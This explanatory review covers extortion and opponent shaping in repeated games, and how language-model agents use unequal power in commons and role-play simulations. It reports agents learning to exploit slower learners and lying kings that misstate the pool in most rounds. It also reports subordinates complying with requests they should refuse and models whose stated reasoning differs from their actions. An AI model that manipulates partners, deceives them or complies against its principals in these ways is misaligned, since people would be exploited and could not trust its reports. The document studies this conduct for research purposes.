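| Very large | Approaches 4.33 | Approaches 1 |

An extortion factor of 1 is fair because both players get the same score, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that produces it. Press and Dyson simulated a factor of 5 against a partner that kept adjusting its strategy slightly to raise its own score. In all ten examples they show, the partner ended up giving the extortioner the highest possible score.

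The extortioner's power comes from not changing its strategy in response to its partner, much like that of Schelling's driver who throws away the steering wheel. A partner that understands this might refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss in the hope of a better deal. Refusing can work only if the extortioner is watching and willing to change its strategy.

The outcome may be very different if both players know the theory. Press and Dyson show that a player can also fix its partner's score anywhere between 1 and 3, although it cannot fix its own. Two such players could agree to set each other's scores to 3, and neither could then gain by defecting.

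### Why extortion fares badly against itself

If two extortioners each enforce a surplus k times the other's, then each surplus must equal k² times itself. For any k above 1, this is possible only if both surpluses are zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that, in a population where successful strategies spread, extortioners meet each other more often as extortion becomes more common, and they earn no surplus from those encounters.

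In several models, extortion does not last. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reports that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless an informational advantage lets extortioners recognise one another. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), strategies that forgive defectors do best in all but the smallest populations.

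*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) explains why population size affects whether extortion spreads. In a population of two, an extortioner spreads because it never scores less than its only rival. In a large population, it also competes with players that earn more from one another than it can earn from any of them.

Extortion can still help a large population become cooperative. Among players that always defect, an extortioner earns the same as everyone else, so extortion can spread by chance. Once extortion has spread, a more cooperative newcomer has an advantage because it earns more than the extortioners earn from each other. When Hilbe and colleagues removed extortionate strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

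Extortion is much more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes that live inside it. A host that extorts its microbes never has to play against another extortionate host. The same would apply to training in which the same agents always hold the advantage.

### Learning to steer a learner

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies with algebra. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built an agent that could learn to influence its partner's learning. A naive learner adjusts its strategy, θ₁, to increase its expected reward against its partner's current strategy, θ₂:

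V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Their agent, LOLA, adjusts its strategy to increase its expected reward after the partner's next update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

The partner's update, Δθ₂, depends on what LOLA does, so LOLA can choose an action partly for what the partner will learn from it. This is called opponent shaping. Another form of it is Advantage Alignment, the rule that made Piche and colleagues' language models reciprocate.

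LOLA looks only one step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which plans over a much longer period. M-FOS treats each repeated game as one move in a larger game, and the partner updates its strategy 100 times over that larger game. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most in total.

Lu and colleagues compared these methods in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and its partner gets −3.

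| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did better with LOLA than with another naive learner, although LOLA took the larger share. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) notes that adding one agent of this kind to a group of naive learners often improves results for everyone, because it prevents them from all settling on defection. With M-FOS, however, the naive learner got less than it would have if both had always defected.

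A fixed extortion strategy can't do that, since its gains depend on its partner gaining too. M-FOS managed it by changing its strategy during the learner's training. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The learner took only a small step after each game, so it was always adjusting to a strategy that M-FOS had already dropped.

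To check this explanation, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS a partner that could see its next strategy and work out the best reply. M-FOS's score fell from −0.51 to −0.71, and its strategy came close to the extortion Press and Dyson described. M-FOS therefore gained partly from its influence over its partner and partly from the partner's slowness.

### A language model as the shaper

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models could do the same. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with public weights, and trained one as a naive learner and the other as a shaper. Their algorithm, ShapeLLM, works as follows:

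1. The two models play an episode of 20 rounds, in five parallel games.
2. The naive learner updates its weights to increase the reward it gets in an episode.
3. The models repeat this until they have played five episodes, which make up one trial.
4. Only then does the shaper update its weights, to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

The shaper's update therefore spans several of its partner's updates. If a move lowers the shaper's payoff in the first episode but makes its partner more generous in the third, training can reinforce that move. Each model's prompt includes the payoffs and the result of the last round, and the shaper's also includes counts of each outcome so far in the trial.

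The table gives average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A fixed extortion strategy that gains anything must leave its partner with more than 1. A partner that always cooperates gets 3 when the extortioner cooperates and 0 when it defects, so it averages 1 if the extortioner cooperates a third of the time. The extortioner then averages

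(1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 4) = 11/3 ≈ 3.67

No fixed extortion strategy can exceed this, so the shaper must have earned its 3.96 some other way. The two scores imply that the shaper defected while its partner cooperated in well over nine rounds out of ten. The partner had not learned to always defect, which would have earned it at least 1.

The course of training suggests why. Both models cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. Like M-FOS, it seems to have changed its behaviour in a way its partner failed to keep up with. Training lasted only 200 to 300 epochs, so the partner might have learned to defect with more training. Still, naive learners of the same kind did learn to defect when paired with each other.

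In Chicken, shaping determined which player scored higher, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it created an inequality that naive pairs did not have. Each player in Chicken gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. In every run with two naive learners, one learned to go straight and the other to swerve. Which one went straight varied between runs, so each averaged 2. When a shaper was paired with a naive learner, the shaper went straight.

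The shaper might have succeeded just because it had more information than its partner. To test this, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in each episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both still ended up with 1.00. In Chicken, the better-informed learner averaged 2.60 and its partner 1.38, but when the researchers relabelled the partner's moves, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and its partner 3.00. The labels had changed how the partner played at the start, and that determined the winner. This is good evidence that a fuller record of the current episode isn't enough to explain the shaper's success. But because the counts reset each episode, the test can't separate the effect of the shaper's memory of earlier episodes from that of its longer-term objective.

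The results mostly held when the researchers changed the prompt or the partner's starting behaviour. The weakest result in the Prisoner's Dilemma came from a prompt that set out the payoffs in a table, where the shaper scored 3.50 and its partner 0.53. The shaper's score is below the ceiling for fixed extortion, but its partner still got less than it would have by always defecting.

### When the partner gains too

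The same ability had the opposite effect in Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting hares is safer, and 90 per cent of naive pairs settled on it. Across all naive pairs, each model averaged 1.30. When one model was a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stags and both models averaged 3.96.

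The shaper had no reason to exploit its partner here, because the best outcome for one was also the best for the other. It only needed to teach its partner that hunting stags was worth the risk.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper 6 instead of 3. The partner's payoffs stayed the same, so it could still gain by defecting against a cooperator. Naive pairs again ended up with 1 each. With a shaper, the pair learned to cooperate, and the shaper scored 5.88 and its partner 2.86. The partner had no more power than in the original game, where it got 0.10, but it did better because the shaper's incentives now favored an outcome that also benefited the partner.

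Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs would not have worked as well. The shaper would then do best to cooperate whatever its partner did, since the total would be 6 instead of 4 if the partner cooperated and 4 instead of 2 if it defected. The partner's best reply would be to defect, and the researchers noted this equilibrium when they considered the design. Piche and colleagues' models had a similar weakness when they learned to maximise combined reward.

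When only one agent can shape the other in these experiments, the result is extortion or something harsher if one agent's best outcome requires the other to lose. If their interests coincide, the shaping can help both agents escape a bad equilibrium.

### When both sides can shape

When both agents could shape each other, they came close to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lu and colleagues' table shows this for two LOLA agents and for two M-FOS agents, which mostly learned tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners, but that two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn reciprocity. However, Lu and colleagues had to introduce M-FOS agents to each other gradually, starting training against naive learners and raising the proportion of M-FOS partners over time.

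Agents can also do badly when each tries to shape the other. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, an agent scores 1 for going straight when its partner swerves, and both score −100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, so they must have crashed in most rounds. Going straight works well for LOLA against a naive learner, which soon learns to swerve, and each LOLA agent assumed that its partner was one. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. Two M-FOS agents that had trained with each other averaged −0.01.

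The agents' abilities also need to be fairly well matched. Foerster and colleagues found no benefit in adding another level of anticipation against LOLA, and hoped that this would prevent an arms race. But M-FOS later scored −0.73 against LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while LOLA scored −2.09, about as badly as a naive learner. Only one of the two methods Lu and colleagues used to train M-FOS produced this result. With the other, both agents scored close to −1, the score for full cooperation.

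In Chicken, the agent that could commit first had the advantage. When M-FOS had to start with a random strategy, LOLA began going straight after a single update, and M-FOS lost, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could choose its first strategy, it won, scoring 0.5 to LOLA's −1.5. An agent that can shape others over a long period may still lose to a simpler one that already refuses to yield.

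### From adapting to extorting to cooperating

LOLA and M-FOS are special learning methods that a developer would have to choose to use. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that extortion and cooperation can both develop under more ordinary training if agents meet a wide enough variety of partners.

The agents were small neural networks with a memory of the current game. They played 100-round games of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 2 and the other scores −1. In half of its games, an agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played an opponent with a fixed strategy, defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Agents were not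 told which kind of opponent they had.

Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then broke the process into steps to find out why, using an algorithm of their own in which an agent learns to predict how games unfold and favours moves that it predicts will pay:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what kind of opponent it faced and to switch to the best reply within the same game.
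2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to exploit this, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating more, first within single games and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

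The third step depends on the agents still learning, because two fixed extortioners hold each other to mutual defection. An extortioner keeps most of the benefit but still rewards its partner for cooperating more, so when two extortioners both adapt, each has a reason to cooperate more. Hilbe and colleagues similarly found that extortioners in evolving populations made it worthwhile for others to become more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues had earlier proposed mutual extortion to explain why LOLA agents cooperate.

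Agents learned to defect instead of cooperate when the researchers made either of two changes to the mixed training. One change was to tell each agent at the start of a game who its partner was and, if the partner was a fixed strategy, that strategy's exact probabilities. The other was to remove the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only with another learner. An agent that already knows its partner's strategy does not need to work it out during the game, and an agent that only ever meets one partner has little reason to learn how to adapt to different ones. In both cases, the agent does not develop the flexibility that would let a partner influence it.

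An agent's vulnerability to extortion therefore helped make cooperation possible. It is dangerous when only one side has it, as in the second step, and useful when both do. Stastny and colleagues' flexible agents faced a related trade-off.

In the second step, the agents learned to extort a partner whose weights could not change. In the third, they trained further with an equal that could shape them in turn, and they stopped extorting and became more cooperative. Weis and colleagues did not then pair these agents with a weaker partner again, so the experiment can't show whether they had lost the ability to extort or still had it but no longer used it.

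Weis and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the result was less reliable. Pairs of extortioners trained with it moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. In the full mixture of partners, agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate.

### Two players and small models

Most of this evidence comes from games with two players and two moves. An exception is the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Two agents trained with a standard algorithm scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS played against such an agent, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the other agent scored −24.62. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each. The pattern is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma,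 although the grid measured only three squares by three.

The evidence on language models is narrower still. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one model with about two billion parameters, and it could only name a move. Larger models might notice that a partner was manipulating them, or be better at manipulating others. Models that can talk could also threaten, bargain or lie before they move.

Shaping a partner no longer requires much knowledge of its inner workings. LOLA in its basic form needs its partner's parameters, and M-FOS observes its partner's strategy in the simplest games. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system, DUOS, to discover a learning rule that, once in use, needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs. DUOS had the best average score in a tournament of five games, including the Coin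 Game, and also did best when paired with itself. The result with itself is weaker evidence that self-interested agents will cooperate, because when DUOS trained against itself, each copy received credit for the average of both copies' payoffs.

A two-player game also removes the defences that matter most in foraging bands. The naive learner can't form a coalition with a third party or leave for another partner.

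## How language models behave when given unequal roles

The following studies give a language model power by describing a role in its prompt and letting it do things that the other agents can't. They don't train the models in these roles, so they can show how models behave while they have a role, but not whether holding power leaves them with a lasting disposition.

### Bosses and kings among people

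The most detailed of these simulations is based on an experiment with people. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 undergraduates into 70 anonymous groups of four. In 36 of the groups, the members shared a pool of $120, and each could take up to $30 in steps of $3. Every $3 taken added only $1 to the taker's earnings. The group then divided whatever was left equally, so player i earned

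zᵢ/3 + (120 − Σⱼ zⱼ)/4

where zᵢ is the amount player i took. Taking $3 therefore earns a player $1 and costs that player 75 cents of the shared remainder, for a net gain of 25 cents. It also costs each of the other three 75 cents. If everyone takes the full $30, each earns $10. If nobody takes anything, each earns $30.

Each group played one of three versions, and played it only once:

- Equal: all four choose at the same time.
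- Boss: three choose first, and the fourth sees their choices before taking up to $30.
- King: the order is the same, but the fourth can take everything that is left.

Having a king sharply reduced a group's earnings, while having a boss made no detectable difference (p = 0.71). The three ordinary players took more when a king would move after them than when everyone was equal. On average, each left $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, so the king could take up to about $70 and took about $48. That gave the king about $21.60 and each of the others about $11.

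The other 34 groups played a version in which each person started with $10 of their own and could pay some of it into a fund that tripled it. The king's power and the possible payoffs were the same as in the pool game, and the ordinary players were about as generous, but kings removed an average of only 63 cents from the fund. The comparable figure for the pool game is $18.16 beyond the first $30, because taking $30 from the pool leaves a king in the same position as neither adding to the fund nor taking from it. Cox and colleagues' explanation is that kings see people who pay in their own money as having given something, but see people who leave money in a common pool as having only held back from taking it.

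These people played only once, so their choices could not affect later rounds. *Power Asymmetry in Repeated Play of Provision and Appropriation Games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2022), a follow-up with repeated play, again found that unequal power reduced what people left for the group, especially when they were taking from a common pool.

### The same roles for language models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* extends the pool game to 12 rounds and uses copies of one language model as all four players. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool stays empty for the rest of the game. The group can take $60 a round ($15 each) from a full pool without shrinking it.

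The simulation has equal, boss and king conditions with the same rules as the human experiment. In a fourth condition, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool before they choose, and can lie. The researchers ran eleven models, including GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, five times in each condition.

| Condition | Games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds | Average fall in survival rate |
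|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52 of 55 | – |
| Boss | 36 of 55 | 34.5% |
| King | 15 of 55 | 72.7% |
| King who announces the pool | 7 of 55 | 87.3% |

The last column compares each model's survival rate with its own rate among equals. Because the models, payoffs and pool stayed the same, the change in the rules must have caused most of the collapses.

Whether the collapses show greed is less clear. Suppose three peasants, as the prompts call the king's subordinates, each take $12 from a full pool and leave $84:

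| King takes | King earns | Each peasant earns | Next round's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $21 | $25 | $120 |
| $24 | $23 | $19 | $120 |
| $84 | $28 | $4 | $0 |

Taking everything earns the king $5 more that round than taking $24, but it ends the game. If the peasants keep taking $12, a king who takes $24 for 11 rounds and everything in the last round earns $281 in total. Even a completely selfish king should preserve the pool until the last round, so emptying it in the first is short-sighted as well as greedy.

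GPT-4o-mini's kings made this mistake in every game. One worked out its payoff for the current round, took $72 of the $78 available, and called the remaining $6 a reasonable amount for regrowth. The model could do the arithmetic, since it answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable amount. But the published prompts don't mention that the pool collapses below $12, so this king may not have been told that leaving $6 would end the game.

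Subordinates also helped to destroy the pool. Peasants run by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often took as much as they could before the king moved, reasoning that he would take whatever they left. People also took more when a king would move after them, though their behavior was less extreme.

Across the eleven models, the pool lasted less time when the leader took a larger share of what the others left (r = −0.86). This correlation follows partly from the rules, because a leader who takes $75 of $84 leaves $9, which ends the game however well the others behave.

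### What the boss's limit does

A boss can take no more than a worker can. Across the six models analysed most closely, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The difference was largest for GPT-5, whose pool lasted all 12 rounds with a boss but only 3.8 with a king. The limit on the boss removed the option of emptying the pool but changed nothing else about the model.

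Agents can sustain a shared pool while dividing it unfairly. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round, while its workers took about $9 each. With a full pool, that gives the boss $25.75 and each worker $18.75, compared with $20 each if all four took $15. The workers had no good way to stop this, because taking more themselves would have shrunk the pool. This is stable and fairly mild exploitation, but it counts as a complete success if only the pool's survival is measured.

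### Models that held back

GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool going in all five games with an uncapped king. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in three and o3 in two.

GPT-4o's peasants usually took $12 each, and its king took modest amounts until the last round. In one game, the king took nothing in the first round and explained that it wanted to encourage the peasants to act sustainably. In round 11, a GPT-4o king still said it was holding back to let the pool recover. In round 12, the last round, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability" any longer. Kings in these games took about $75 in that round.

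Gemini-3.1-Flash reached the same result in a different way. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while its king, the most powerful agent, held back to protect the pool and exceeded that share in only one round out of 12. However, the researchers set the models to choose their most likely response each time, and Gemini's five games came out the same on every measure, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

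Neither exception sustained the pool in every game when the king could lie about it. GPT-4o's pool survived in three of five games. Gemini's collapsed after three rounds in every game, and its king took about half of what the peasants left.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes GPT-4o as the model closest to people, because its kings took an average of $17.40 in the first round and the human figure was $18.16. But the human figure counts only what kings took beyond the first $30. The study's figures for what the peasants left are also averages per peasant, not totals. Putting everyone on the same scale gives a different picture:

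| King | Left by the other three | Taken by the king | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% |

GPT-4o's kings took far less than human kings. This isn't evidence that they were kinder, because the human kings played only once and had no future rounds to consider. In the last round of the simulation, which better matches the human game, GPT-4o's kings took more than human kings did.

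### Lies and stated reasons

In the condition where kings announced the size of the pool, the six closely analysed models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of these figures were too low, which gives peasants a reason to take less and leaves more for the king. But the purpose wasn't always selfish. One o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing. The prompt told kings that their figure didn't have to be true, so these results are weak evidence of whether models would lie without such permission.

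Adding the announcement to an uncapped king's powers shortened the life of the pool by only 0.7 rounds on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). It had a clearer effect on how the pool was divided. The equality score, calculated as in the apple experiments, fell by 0.10, and kings took a larger share of what the others left.

The researchers also asked two people to label 360 of the models' written explanations as prosocial, meaning concerned with everyone's outcome, or individualistic. The table gives the percentage labelled prosocial for three models, with the subordinate's figure first and the leader's second:

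| Model | Boss condition | King condition | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88, 78 | 87, 90 | 88, 50 |
| GPT-5 | 90, 80 | 35, 25 | 31, 0 |
| o3 | 68, 83 | 62, 78 | 50, 14 |

In the study, GPT-5 gave more prosocial explanations as a subordinate than as a leader, but o3 gave more prosocial ones as a boss or king, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher as a king than as a peasant. The study's conclusion that subordinates generally reason more prosocially than leaders therefore does not hold for every model. As leaders, all three models became much less prosocial when they could also lie. Each figure is based on about ten explanations, so small differences mean little.

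Models' explanations can also differ from their behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B agents in the king role wrote about balancing extraction with conservation and then took $60 in the first round, which cut the next round's pool from $120 to $30.

### Role names and other limits

A model told that it is a king might take a lot because kings in books do. To test this, the king condition was rerun on two models with "king" and "peasant" replaced by neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in every game and took 98 per cent of what the others left. GPT-4o still preserved it in every game and took 30 per cent, almost exactly as before. This is good evidence that the title didn't cause either model's behaviour. The other nine models may be more sensitive to names, and the test didn't cover the boss or lying-king conditions.

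With more randomness in the models' responses, GPT-4o's pool survived in four games out of five instead of all five. GPT-4o-mini's never survived under a king at any setting. Five games per condition are enough to establish differences as large as GPT-4o-mini's, but not the smaller ones for models such as o3, whose games ranged from collapsing early to lasting all 12 rounds.

The game's exact end point was known in advance, which gave GPT-4o's king its reason to stop holding back. The agents also couldn't talk, punish the leader, form a coalition or leave, so they had none of the defences that foragers use.

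Other studies have added institutions such as elections and punishment. According to *PAVE* (2026), GPT-4 agents sharing a common resource in one experiment could vote on policies and choose a leader, and groups with elected leaders lasted longer and did better than leaderless ones. A leader's power may therefore help a group when its members can choose the leader. *PAVE* also describes an experiment in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the punishing institution and cooperated, while models trained to reason at length tended to join the other one and exploit it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) combines managers, elections and punishment in one game that lets researchers vary how visible punishment is.

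Developers have since released stronger models than most of those in these experiments. More capable models might plan far enough ahead to avoid emptying the pool in the first round. They might also get better at taking as much as possible from the pool without depleting it, as GPT-5's boss did.

### Complete power in a simpler game

Holding power does not necessarily make language models greedy. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models in the dividing role tended towards an equal split, which is more generous than people usually are. Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave away more than half, while Qwen kept more for itself. Longer system prompts, such as those used for DeepSeek and Grok, made several models even more generous.

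Models may behave differently in the dictator game and the king's game because the fair answer is easier to recognise in the dictator game. Half the money is an obvious fair share, whereas a king has to work out a fair share from a regrowth rule and three other agents' choices. The dictator game is also a textbook experiment, so a generous split is weak evidence of how the same model would use power in an unfamiliar setting.

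### Guards and prisoners

Before these resource games, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, tested how models talk to one another when one has authority. One model played a prison guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The design follows the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. Psychologists still dispute that experiment's value as evidence.

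The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with five open-weight models. In each, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. Some prompts made the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, while others did not specify their personalities. Two of the models, Mixtral and Mistral2, failed in most of their conversations, for example by speaking as the wrong character, so the main analysis covers Llama3, Command-r and Orca2.

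An automatic classifier nearly always rated the guard's messages as more toxic than the prisoner's. Telling the guard to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points compared with giving it no set personality, and telling it to be respectful lowered the share by about 12. The share of the guard's own messages that were toxic was about 7 percentage points higher when the prisoner was peaceful than when the prisoner had no set personality.

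Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a set personality, and Campedelli and colleagues conclude that assigning the roles was enough to produce them. But the prompts still described a prison and told the guard to maintain order and control. The study didn't test equals in a similar setting, so it can't separate the effect of authority from that of the prison scenario. Toxicity usually stayed level or peaked early and then fell, which looks more like a model playing a familiar character than one gradually corrupted by power.

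The guards also used their authority to grant requests. Prisoners played by Llama3 got the extra yard time in 65 per cent of conversations, and those played by Command-r got it in about half, though very few prisoners escaped with any model. The prisoner's success depended much more on the size of the request and the guard's personality than on the guard's power, which was the same throughout.

### The subordinate's side

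An agent can more easily exploit others that do as they are told. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) tested how status affects compliance by having one agent make a request that a second agent should refuse, such as for a dirty joke. The researchers varied which agent had the higher status and used GPT-5 to judge whether the second agent complied. Agents were more likely to comply when they had the lower status.

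*PAVE* describes an older example of the same tendency, a 2023 simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. GPT-3 and GPT-4 played participants and gave a stranger increasingly severe shocks when an authority told them to. Everyday requests are a better test because they have no well-known result for the models to copy.

In the 2026 study, status alone made the subordinate more willing to comply, whereas an agent in Chicken yields because it would lose more by resisting. A despotic norm could therefore form among language models even if the high-ranking agent could not punish anyone.

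### Rank that nobody assigned

Language models can also become unequal when they start with the same role. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave each agent a small square of a shared canvas, with no goal and no score for the picture as a whole. Every agent could see the entire canvas but change only its own square. At first, the agents made elaborate separate pictures and hardly influenced one another. When Auber limited how much the agents could say about the canvas, they began to converge, and some attracted more attention than others.

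The differences became much clearer when the agents also had to predict what the canvas would look like next and could see a ranking of all the agents by accuracy. Agents then preferred to imitate the best predictors. Auber calls the experiments preliminary. Because this last version gave agents both the ranking and a reason to follow those at the top, the design may have created much of the hierarchy it was meant to reveal. A high rank meant that other agents copied an agent, but it didn't let that agent take anything from them.

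*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) examines how such influence affects a group. The agents in the study chose whom to consult, and some became much more central than others. Favouring agents who were already prominent made the group more accurate when those agents were also more capable. But false claims from central agents spread further than those from agents at the edge of the network.

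Whether agents need each other's skills also matters. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) simulated a society of DeepSeek-V3 agents and found that family membership and social identity together shaped who gained authority when everyone had the same skills. The effect disappeared when the agents had complementary skills. This may be because agents who need each other's skills have to deal with those outside their own family, which gives outsiders some bargaining power.

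Larger groups don't always form steep hierarchies either. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) let teams of between four and 64 agents organise their own work, and even the largest formed no more than two layers of management. The agents also invented new roles for each task. An agent that directs the others on one task and follows them on the next has little chance to gain lasting power.

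## Whether exploitation learned in training carries over to other settings

A role described in a prompt ends with the game, but training changes the model itself, so its effects could outlast the power that produced them. An agent that learned to exploit weaker partners could keep any of three things:

- A habit tied to one game: it repeats the moves that paid in training whenever it recognises that game, and behaves normally elsewhere.
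- A conditional rule: it takes when it is strong and yields when it is weak, in any setting where it can tell which it is.
- A general readiness to exploit: it takes more than other agents would in most settings, with or without an advantage.

What an agent learns probably depends on how the trainer assigns the roles, since only an agent that is sometimes in the weaker role has a reason to learn when to yield. A language model may have learned this already, because its pretraining text describes many people who had to yield.

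### Results that would tell them apart

Suppose two agents each demand a share of ten coins, and one of them is always strong during training. If their demands total more than ten, the strong agent gets what it asked for and the weak one gets what is left, minus a one-coin fine. The researchers then switch learning off and test the agent that was strong when it is still strong, when it is weak, and when the two agents are equal, in which case demands totaling more than ten leave both with nothing. They repeat the tests with a new task, dividing ten hours on a shared computer, and then run both sets of tests on agents trained among equals.

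The table gives invented average demands to show the pattern that each explanation predicts:

| Test | Trained among equals | Habit tied to the coin game | Conditional rule | General readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, strong | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Coins, equal | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Coins, weak | 4 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Computer time, strong | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Computer time, equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Computer time, weak | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

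An agent that demands 9 coins from an equally powerful partner demanding 5 gets nothing, when it could have had 5. A high demand in this case suggests that the agent is not simply responding to its incentives. If it also demands too much computer time from an equal, the behavior is not just a habit tied to coins.

An agent with the conditional rule passes every test in which the agents have equal power. It behaves differently from agents trained among equals only when the researchers make it strong again. In that position, it demands 9, while agents trained among equals demand 6.

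### Cooperative training that worked in another game

The clearest evidence that social behaviour can carry over from one game to another concerns cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the Red-Black Game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, teammates argue in turn and then vote on what to do. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for three, five and ten times as much, which makes defecting more tempting.

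The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate examples from a larger model, Kimi-K2. They kept only examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated and argued from the good of everyone, and discarded any in which it reasoned in terms of retaliation. In versions of the game with unfamiliar stories, teams of five unmodified Qwen models cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds, and teams of five trained ones in 95.6 per cent. Training the same model on general reasoning problems instead raised the figure to only 31 per cent, so the content of the examples mattered.

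The new setting was Sugarscape, a simulated economy in which 100 agents move around a grid gathering sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. Half use up sugar quickly and the other half spice, so they need to trade. After agreeing on a trade, each agent can keep its word or cheat. The researchers told every agent to act as an exploiter. Even so, 91.5 per cent of encounters between trained agents ended in a completed trade, compared with 21.6 per cent between unmodified ones. Among the trained agents, 85 per cent of deaths were from old age and the rest from starvation. Among the unmodified ones, only 13 per cent were from old age.

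The training evidently had a stronger effect than a direct instruction to exploit, but it is less clear what carried over. Hsing and colleagues ran the general-reasoning control only in the Red-Black Game, so part of the improvement in Sugarscape may come from better negotiating. The trained agents' trading also changed far more than their professed moral outlook, which was recorded as a score from −1 to 1 that agents revised after each encounter. Among trained agents, that score moved only from −0.80 to about −0.75. The test also doesn't show how trained agents would treat a partner who couldn't refuse, because they met only each other.

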